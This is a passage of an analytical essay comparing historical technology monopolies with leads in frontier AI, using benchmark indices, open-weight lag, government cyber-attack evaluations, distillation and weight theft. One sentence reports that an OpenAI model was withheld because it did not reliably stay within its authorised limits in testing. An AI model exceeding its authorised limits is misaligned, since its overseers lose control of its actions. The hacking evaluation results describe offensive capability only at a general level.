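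Hidden rivals create the opposite bias, because discovering an earlier rival can only shorten the estimated monopoly. If another country's codebreakers found differential cryptanalysis in the 1980s and told nobody, the real exclusive period was shorter than 15 years. This bias affects methods far more than weapons, because a foreign power would struggle to hide an atomic test or a fleet of aircraft for decades.

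The list understates how long a capability can stay exclusive, because some monopolies ended when their targets disappeared, before any rival caught up. The war ended before anyone matched the Allied work on Enigma, and Venona closed for lack of material. Both might otherwise have stayed exclusive much longer.

The well-known cases probably overstate how long monopolies usually last. Historians have little to write about when a monopoly collapses after six months, unless the technology was as important as the hydrogen bomb. The list also contains only narrow projects that a government or a firm could guard. Kokotajlo recalls that England passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the blueprints and expertise anyway. He thinks whole economies leak far more than single projects, so adding such cases would lower the typical duration.

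Earlier studies are also biased. Bostrom's choice of races favours short gaps. Brow wrote that he chose stealth "primarily due to its longevity", so it is poor evidence of how long an advantage normally lasts. None of the six holders was a closed state, and it is unclear how this affects the result, since a closed state might guard a secret better but have fewer scientists to keep it ahead.

The choice of start and end dates can make a monopoly look longer or shorter. Counting the atomic monopoly from the discovery of fission would add more than six years, and ending it when the Soviet Union had bombs in quantity would add about four. Dating the Enigma monopoly from the British success instead of the Polish one shortens it by seven years and lowers the median of the six exclusive periods from about 14 years to about 10.

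The estimated rate at which rivals match a capability depends almost entirely on which cases are counted. Rivals matched four of the six capabilities during a combined 102 years of monopoly, or about one every 25 years. Leaving out Enigma and Venona, which nobody seems to have been trying to match, gives one every 14 years. The three American-Soviet gaps in Ord's table give one every two years.

Even without these biases, six cases would be too few to estimate the median duration precisely. If they were a random sample, there would be about a 3% chance that all six fell on the same side of the true median. The median would therefore very probably lie between the shortest and the longest, a range from three years to at least 34.

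## How long leads in frontier AI have lasted so far

In frontier AI, the leads that outsiders can measure have lasted weeks or months, much less time than any of the six secret monopolies. Frontier models are the most capable of their time or close to it, and companies usually announce a new one when customers can start using it. A lead that comes from a model the company keeps to itself is much harder to measure.

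### Seven weeks at the top

Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. The best models come close to a perfect score on most benchmarks within one to three years, so no single benchmark can track progress for long. Epoch AI, a research group, combines dozens of them into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Few models have results on every benchmark, but many benchmarks have some models in common, and Epoch uses this overlap to put all the results on one scale.

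On this index, OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times between then and June 2026, and that the median model kept it for about seven weeks. After GPT-4, OpenAI's o1 held the lead longest, for just over three months.

Companies stay ahead longer than their models do, because the next leading model often comes from the same company. Globaia, which charts Epoch's data, counts only 12 times that the lead has passed from one company to another since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, or roughly once every three and a half months.

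Some of these changes in the lead may be noise. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead from OpenAI's o1 at the end of March 2025, with 144.6 points against 142.7. Epoch AI gives 90% confidence intervals of 142.6 to 147.3 for Gemini and 140.9 to 143.7 for o1. The intervals overlap, so Gemini may not have been better. OpenAI's o3 passed Gemini 16 days later.

The lead was still changing hands in November 2026. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon that month on a different index, run by Artificial Analysis.

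A company's time at the top of an index corresponds to an exclusive period, unless a rival privately has a better model. The secrecy period ends when the company announces the model. After that, the company can hide only its method, as the American government did after Hiroshima.

### How far behind open models are

A trained model consists of learned numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models private. Other companies, including Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China, let anyone download theirs. Once an open-weight model matches a closed one, the closed model's maker can no longer control who has that capability.

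*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts back from the day each open model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score. The scores come from an Artificial Analysis index that puts models from different years on a common scale.

| Open-weight model | Weights public | Days behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
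| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | 4 November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 1 December 2026 | 175 |

The lag grows until the next open model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model on 3 December, when it was 93 days behind.

An open model's lag on release day can be much shorter than the closed models' exclusive period. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out, but *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on the WeirdML test, found that open models had taken more than a year to match GPT-4. Both figures can be right because Llama 3.1 405B matched GPT-4 and some newer closed models at the same time, and the lag counts only from the release of the newest one it matched.

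DeepSeek-R1 shows how fast a rival can follow once it knows that something is possible. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept the training method secret. DeepSeek published R1, an open model of the same kind, 130 days later, on 20 January 2025. The WeirdML analysis concluded that R1 had not fully caught up, so open models took at least four months to match o1-preview. DeepSeek may have started work before OpenAI's announcement, in which case R1 took longer than 130 days to develop.

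Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had been four months behind since January, or 8 points on the index. Epoch AI had earlier estimated three months and 7 points.

The lag in months and the gap in points do not match well. The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take almost seven months. The mismatch is probably partly because closed models improve in jumps. The first closed model to reach an open model's score often beats it by several points, and a lag in months does not count those points. In June 2026, for example, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, about as much as a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model already scored 60 (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*).

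Another way to measure the gap is by the length of task a model can complete half the time. The research group METR estimates this for each model, measuring tasks by how long they take a human. From METR's data, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) calculated that open models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones. The length of task closed models can handle has doubled every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead means they can do tasks about 1.74 times as long. For open models, that length has doubled every 3.9 months, so they are catching up on this measure.

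A government may care more about the gap between countries. Epoch AI found that every model to lead its index since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models followed seven months behind on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The United States has therefore led for more than three years, although China has usually matched each level of capability in well under a year.

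### Hacking ability

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has measured the lag between closed and open models in computer hacking. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, some easy enough for a novice and some that normally need ten years' experience, then compared the release dates of open and closed models with similar success rates.

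AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier, but AISI considers the simulations weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. Open models from the first nine months of 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind, so the gap seems to have narrowed.

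### What benchmark scores leave out

Developers can train their models on public benchmarks, deliberately or by accident, which raises their scores more than it improves the models at anything else. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones understated the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If so, Epoch's four months could be nearly eight. The analysis also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often use open models on other companies' servers, which may run them badly. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis rebuilt its main index so that developers could not train on most of it, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

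Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks that open models can look strong on tests but cope less well with unfamiliar work (Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). He has an interest in this conclusion because his company sells closed models, but he bases it on AISI's result for the longer attacks. The lag also varies with the task, and was about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

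Scores also don't account for price, where open models have an advantage. AISI's long attack cost about $85 per run with Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. A rival that can afford many more attempts may succeed with a less capable model.

### The 32-step network attack

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations, became the first model to complete The Last Ones, an AISI simulation. The model starts with access to one part of a small company network of about 20 computers and has to take over the network in 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The network has no defenders, and the designers built in a route through it.

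Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to AISI. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. gentic.news put GPT-5.5's first result at 2 of 10. By mid-May it had reached 3 of 10, and a newer version of Mythos Preview had reached 6, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. AISI dates both models to April, so for a few weeks at most, counting from the published results, Anthropic was the only company with a model that could complete the attack. Restricting access to Mythos Preview did not stop OpenAI from building a model that could also complete it.

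Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model known to finish the simulated network attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, reported on 23 July that the model succeeded in one of 10 attempts. Moonshot later released the weights, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms. By that standard, the closed models' monopoly lasted a little over three months.

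But one success in ten is weak evidence of a match. A model with a 30% success rate would finish at most once in about 15% of ten-attempt trials, so Kimi K3 could be as good as Mythos Preview was in April, but its other results suggest that it is not. It averaged 17 steps, close to Opus 4.6, which was five months older. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, it never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. The security firm Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that it solved none of the problems in the firm's hardest set.

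No open-weight model is known to have matched Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 attempts at the simulated attack in April. Kimi K3.1 Pro may be able to, but its high score on a general index is poor evidence of that, because Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on the same index but about five months behind on the simulated attack.

By December the closed models had moved well ahead. AISI had spent five months building a harder simulation, Zero Energy, with stronger defences and no planted route. GPT-6 Astra completed it in all 11 finished runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive said, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). OpenAI may be alone in having this capability, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero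 Energy* (2026) gives no results for other companies' models.

### Models that outsiders cannot use

Companies have working models before they release them, and some they never release. Metz reports in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* that an unreleased OpenAI system solved a million-dollar math problem in early September 2026 that had gone unsolved for decades. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by the same model, which The Next Web reported was still unreleased. The September announcement ended the secrecy, but only OpenAI could use the model for at least another month. Similarly, the American government announced stealth technology in 1980 but kept the aircraft to itself.

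OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in late September that the company had shelved it because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after that report. Without a public comparison of the two models, outsiders cannot tell how much capability the company was keeping private during those weeks.

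Pre-release testing gives another minimum for the gap between private and public models. AISI had access to GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, about a week before the launch. Companies rarely publish the date on which a model first worked, so the true gap could be much longer than any of these figures.

The delay before release can distort the measured lag between closed and open models in either direction. If a closed laboratory waits four months to release each model and an open one waits one month, a measured lag of four months means a real lag of seven. If both wait equally long, the measured lag is correct. Raschka accepts that laboratories may have reached the scores earlier in private.

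A pause by the leader can also shorten a lead. In early December Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws*. Six weeks is almost as long as the median model stays at the top of Epoch's index.

The closest parallel to IBM and GCHQ came on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to resist future quantum computers. An unreleased version of Claude had found the results. One paper describes a way for a quantum computer to solve some of the problems behind two new encryption standards faster than earlier methods, but only for keys far larger than anyone uses. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026),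 Anthropic said it had shown drafts to outside cryptographers and the American government before publishing.

The length of the secrecy period is unknown because Anthropic did not say when the model found the results. Martin (2026) reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that rumours had circulated for two weeks, some wrongly claiming that the model had broken RSA. Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne complained that there had been little reason to keep a harmless result secret for so long. Anthropic's result could not break real ciphers, so its quick publication is poor evidence of what a laboratory would do with a method that could. IBM waited about 20 years to explain one such method, differential cryptanalysis.

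## Whether the historical durations apply to AI

Some writers expect leads in frontier AI to stay as short as they have been so far, because many capable rivals are pursuing the same technology. Others think the length hardly matters, because even a lead of a few months could be decisive if AI systems begin to speed up AI research.

### The case for short monopolies

The case for expecting short monopolies has five premises:

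1. Several companies and at least two governments badly want the most capable AI.
2. Researchers in many countries work on the same methods, so rivals start from nearly the same knowledge.
3. Staff move between companies and take what they know with them.
4. A company that releases a model proves to everyone that its abilities are possible.
5. A finished model is a file, so a thief can copy the whole capability at once.

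The first two premises also held for the atomic bomb and public-key cryptography, the two shortest monopolies. DeepSeek released a competing reasoning model soon after OpenAI released its first, which supports the fourth premise.

The fifth premise has no precedent among the six cases. Fuchs's documents told the Soviet Union how to build an implosion bomb, but it still needed almost four years to make the plutonium and test a copy. Someone who copies a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* points out that the files can fill terabytes, but that copying them would be trivial for anyone with free access. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do all the mental work people do.)

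Stolen weights lose value quickly, though. Aschenbrenner conceded in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness that stealing GPT-4 without the methods used to train it would not help China much. Since the median leading model stays ahead for about seven weeks, a thief would have to steal new weights repeatedly to keep up.

Ord uses the wartime record to estimate how fast AI secrets would leak. He guesses that even a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos would lose its key ideas within roughly two months to two years of each breakthrough. By his dates, the Soviet Union had a summary of the MAUD report two months after British physicists finished it, and learned of the plutonium route about two years after American scientists isolated plutonium. Ord concludes that rival AI teams would be only slightly behind the leader, so safety research can't wait until someone has built a general intelligence.

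The bomb only partly supports that conclusion, because the Soviet Union was still four years behind even with the stolen design. Rivals in AI would be close behind only if ideas are the main thing they lack. Ord also accepts that the Soviet success may have depended on unusual circumstances, such as a large existing spy network and many communist sympathisers. He suggests that belief in open technology might similarly motivate leakers today.

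### What insiders have taken

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential files to a personal account from May 2022 to May 2023. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the files covered Google's AI chips, a component of its data-centre networks, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. In 2025 prosecutors counted more than 1,000 files. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that Ding founded a company in China in 2023, and that one of the company's documents proposed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform.

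A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that he knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The theft counts stood, and he received a sentence one day short of a year. He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

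Ding's files resemble plans of the uranium plants at Oak Ridge more than the design of the bomb. A company that had them would still need to buy the chips and build the data centre. The case shows that one employee could take a great deal of material over a year, but it is poor evidence of how much time any Chinese company saved.

OpenAI's own staff also worried about its security. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that anyone with access to the code could see the technical details of many projects. The Manhattan Project compartmentalized information much more strictly and still failed to stop Fuchs from spying. In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. A court filing describes his regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit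 him for a new AI venture. Prosecutors have not yet proved the charge.

### Learning from a rival's answers

Developers can use distillation to learn from a stronger model without a spy. They put questions to the model, collect its answers and train their own model on them. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes an early case. In November 2024, two months after OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They translated these with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples to train Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

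American companies have complained of much larger efforts. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which helps to explain why such a campaign is hard to spot. In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes a Chinese industry researcher who replied that distillation is a common technique and that Anthropic wants to protect its monopoly.

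By September the American government had sided with the companies. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that three agencies accused six Chinese firms of large-scale distillation. OpenAI publicly accused Moonshot of distillation at the end of that month, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026). IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* adds that OpenAI found related activity among more than 15,000 users and linked a core group of them to Moonshot, which had earlier denied building its models this way.

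Unnamed sources have also claimed that Moonshot relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's answers to train Kimi K3.1 Pro. If they are right, this distillation would help explain why the model trailed closed models by only 64 days on one index. Nobody has published server logs or training data that would confirm or refute the claim.

People close to the dispute disagree about how much distillation has narrowed the gap. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people who know how Chinese developers work called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer. Distillation can begin only after a company lets outsiders use a model, and it does not reproduce the full capabilities of the original. It therefore better explains how rivals follow closely than how one might overtake the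 leader.

A single company can do little to stop distillation while its competitors sell models nearly as good. Anthropic said early evidence suggested that new safeguards had cut the data distillers collected by 90 to 99%. Sources cited by IBTimes UK say the Chinese laboratories then turned to OpenAI.

### Chips, electricity and withheld models

Scarce equipment could make AI leads last longer, as it did with stealth aircraft. Training and running frontier models takes enormous numbers of advanced chips and a lot of electricity. The United States restricts sales of these chips to China and announced tighter limits on 16 November 2026. A rival that stole a model's weights but had few chips could run only a few copies.

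Aschenbrenner doubted in 2024 that a shortage of chips would hold China back for long. In Situational Awareness he estimated that a Chinese AI chip gave between a third and half as much performance per dollar as a comparable American one, and wrote that China had built about as much new electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. He guessed that export controls roughly tripled the cost of computing for Chinese laboratories, while stolen algorithms could be worth a tenfold increase in computing or more. If both guesses are right, theft would more than offset the controls.

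Controls on equipment have not yet produced anything like the stealth monopoly. Chinese models have followed American ones by about seven months on average, and the controls may account for some of that lag. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that restrictions on materials and restrictions on information can reinforce each other. Its example is the Anglo-American control of uranium ore, which Soviet spying undermined.

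*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* also argues that spying matters less if AI improves mainly because companies train larger models on more chips, since spies would have no equivalent of the implosion design to steal. Spies also can't easily pass on what researchers call taste, the sense of which problems are worth working on. Leads would last longest if progress depended on both scale and taste, because spies couldn't easily copy either.

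A company can also prevent distillation by keeping a model to itself, since outsiders then can't collect its answers. But rivals can still match the model through their own research, as OpenAI did within weeks with the restricted Claude Mythos Preview.

### How much security could add

Aschenbrenner wanted the laboratories to disconnect their data centres from the internet, vet and monitor researchers, and have several people approve any code before it ran. He thought this could work because only dozens of people at a laboratory need to know in detail how a given breakthrough works. He noted that some trading firms protect secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. But a security expert told him that China could probably still steal the model weights from a private company if it made this its top priority.

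Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND defined five levels of security for AI models, from one that keeps out hobby hackers to one that would have to withstand the best state intelligence services, which can spend years recruiting insiders and tampering with hardware. Nevo told AI Frontiers that most laboratory work does not require direct access to the weights, so the strictest rules would apply only to small groups. He was less hopeful about models in public use, because nobody knows a reliable way to connect one to the internet and be sure attackers can't extract its weights. Researchers have recovered parts of an OpenAI model by sending it queries.

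Security also slows research. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026, according to one person familiar with the company. Groves faced a similar choice between security and speed when he hired physicists during the war.

In 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that American laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to China within two years, and that without the leaks they would be years ahead. They are months ahead, which fits his prediction. But the short lead could also be due to independent rediscovery or distillation, or he may have overestimated the lead they would otherwise have had.

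### How a short lead could be decisive

The argument that a short lead could still be decisive needs four premises:

1. AI systems become able to do much of the research that improves AI.
2. The leader's research then runs several times faster than before.
3. Followers do not speed up as much, or not until later.
4. The leader can turn better AI into power before the others catch up or interfere.

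Suppose the leader is four months ahead when its AI triples the speed of its research. Over the next four months, it makes a year's worth of progress at the old rate. The gap then depends on how fast the follower worked during those four months.

| Follower's pace | Gap after four months, measured in ordinary progress |
|---|---|
| Normal | 12 months |
| Twice normal | 8 months |
| Three times normal | 4 months |

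A follower at the normal pace has just reached the point where the leader began to accelerate. If it now triples its speed, it remains a year of ordinary progress behind, or four months in calendar time. In the last row, where both speed up at once, the follower can cover the gap in 40 days. The same technology can therefore make a lead both more valuable and shorter.

Followers could speed up early if the leader sells its best models, because their researchers can use them too. Theft of a model would have the same effect. Aschenbrenner worried most about China stealing the weights of a model that could do AI research, since the American lead would then vanish. The leader would gain most by keeping such a model secret and secure, which laboratories have found difficult.

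Aschenbrenner's example of a decisive lead is the 1991 Gulf War, which he thinks showed the effect of being 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology. To gain 20 years from a four-month lead, a country would have to make progress 60 times as fast as normal. He imagines a century of military progress in less than a decade, a little over ten times the normal pace. At ten times the normal pace, a four-month lead would yield a little over three years of progress, and gaining 20 years would take a two-year lead. His arithmetic therefore better supports the claim that a lead of two or three years could be decisive than the claim that "mere months" could. To argue that months could be enough, he relies on particular abilities, such as hacking good enough to shut down an enemy's armed forces.

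Public measurements do not show such an acceleration. The best score on Epoch AI's index has recently risen by 14 points a year, and triple that pace would be roughly 42. The comparison is rough, because some points may take more research than others. The index also covers few models that companies keep private, so it could miss a recent speed-up inside one laboratory.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets two conditions for a decisive military advantage from superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental work. The gain would have to come very suddenly, since rivals could keep up with gradual improvements, and it would have to defeat an opponent's nuclear deterrent, which is harder to do now than in 1945. Katzke and Futerman add that nuclear-armed rivals who believed this was about to happen might attack the leader's data centres or chip factories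 first. With AI, followers would have a stronger motive to strike first than the leader, unlike in the late 1940s, when the Americans debated a preventive war while they were ahead.

Rivals might not know when to act. Filter papers detected the first Soviet nuclear test, but the Modern War Institute points out that nothing similar would reveal a superintelligence. Its developer might also take time to recognise that it had built one.

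### Does power depend on adoption?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects depend on how quickly people and institutions adopt it, which they expect to take decades. If they are right, a lead of a few months in building models would give a country little power. The Modern War Institute cites the scholar Jeffrey Ding, who makes a similar point about electricity and the internet. Those technologies took years or decades to spread, and he thinks a country's ability to absorb such a technology often matters more than inventing it first.

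*AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, reports interviews with senior American officials and experts, who often described adoption as the decisive factor for armies. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, compared an army that can't absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut". GCHQ's neglect of public-key cryptography is a good historical example of failing to adopt a technology.

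But some uses of AI do not need wide adoption. A small team could use a model to break into computer networks, and a laboratory can use its own model for research without persuading anyone else to adopt it. Bletchley Park also shared its secret with few people, although navies and armies still had to act on the decrypts. Hacking has limits too, because victims who notice an intrusion can repair the flaw that allowed it.

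Pruet and colleagues describe a case between these extremes. If AI made research on detecting submarines ten times faster from 2030, ten years would bring a century of progress, and submarines that carry nuclear missiles might no longer be able to hide. But someone would still have to manufacture the sensors and put them in the sea.

### The warning from 1945 to 1949

The atomic monopoly did not give the United States control of the Soviet Union, because the Americans had few bombs, the Red Army was strong in Europe and Truman did not want to start a war. AI would remove part of the first problem, because a company can copy a model in moments and run as many copies as its chips allow. The other problems would remain, because drones and missile defences still need factories and a government might still refuse to attack.

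The comparison with the American atomic monopoly weakens the claim that a short lead in AI would be decisive more than it first appears to. The Soviet Union had no atomic weapons before 1949, whereas a country that led in AI today would face rivals that could destroy its cities. For a short lead to be decisive, AI would have to overcome that threat, which the United States never faced during its monopoly.

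### What AI has in common with each case

| Case | What AI shares with it | What is different about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Strong rivals, public proof that it works, and very large plants | A thief can copy the finished product, and nobody can detect a success from the air |
| Enigma | A small group can use a hidden capability, and a victim who notices can react | Rivals want the same capability for themselves |
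| Venona | A company can't take back answers that a rival has already collected | Rivals can put new questions to each new model |
| Public-key cryptography | Outsiders know the problem and work on it in public | Companies sell the result, and testing ideas takes many chips |
| Differential cryptanalysis | The product is public but the design method is secret | Many capable outsiders study the field |
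| Stealth aircraft | Rivals need scarce equipment and skills that documents can't convey | Several rivals are already trying |

The conditions that kept stealth and differential cryptanalysis exclusive for so long do not apply to any current AI model, because rivals are already working on the same thing. They could apply to a discovery made with a model. If a company used an unreleased model to find a new way of breaking ciphers and told nobody, outsiders might not look for it, just as they did not look for differential cryptanalysis. They would probably have an equally capable model within months, but to find the method, someone would still have to ask the model the right question.
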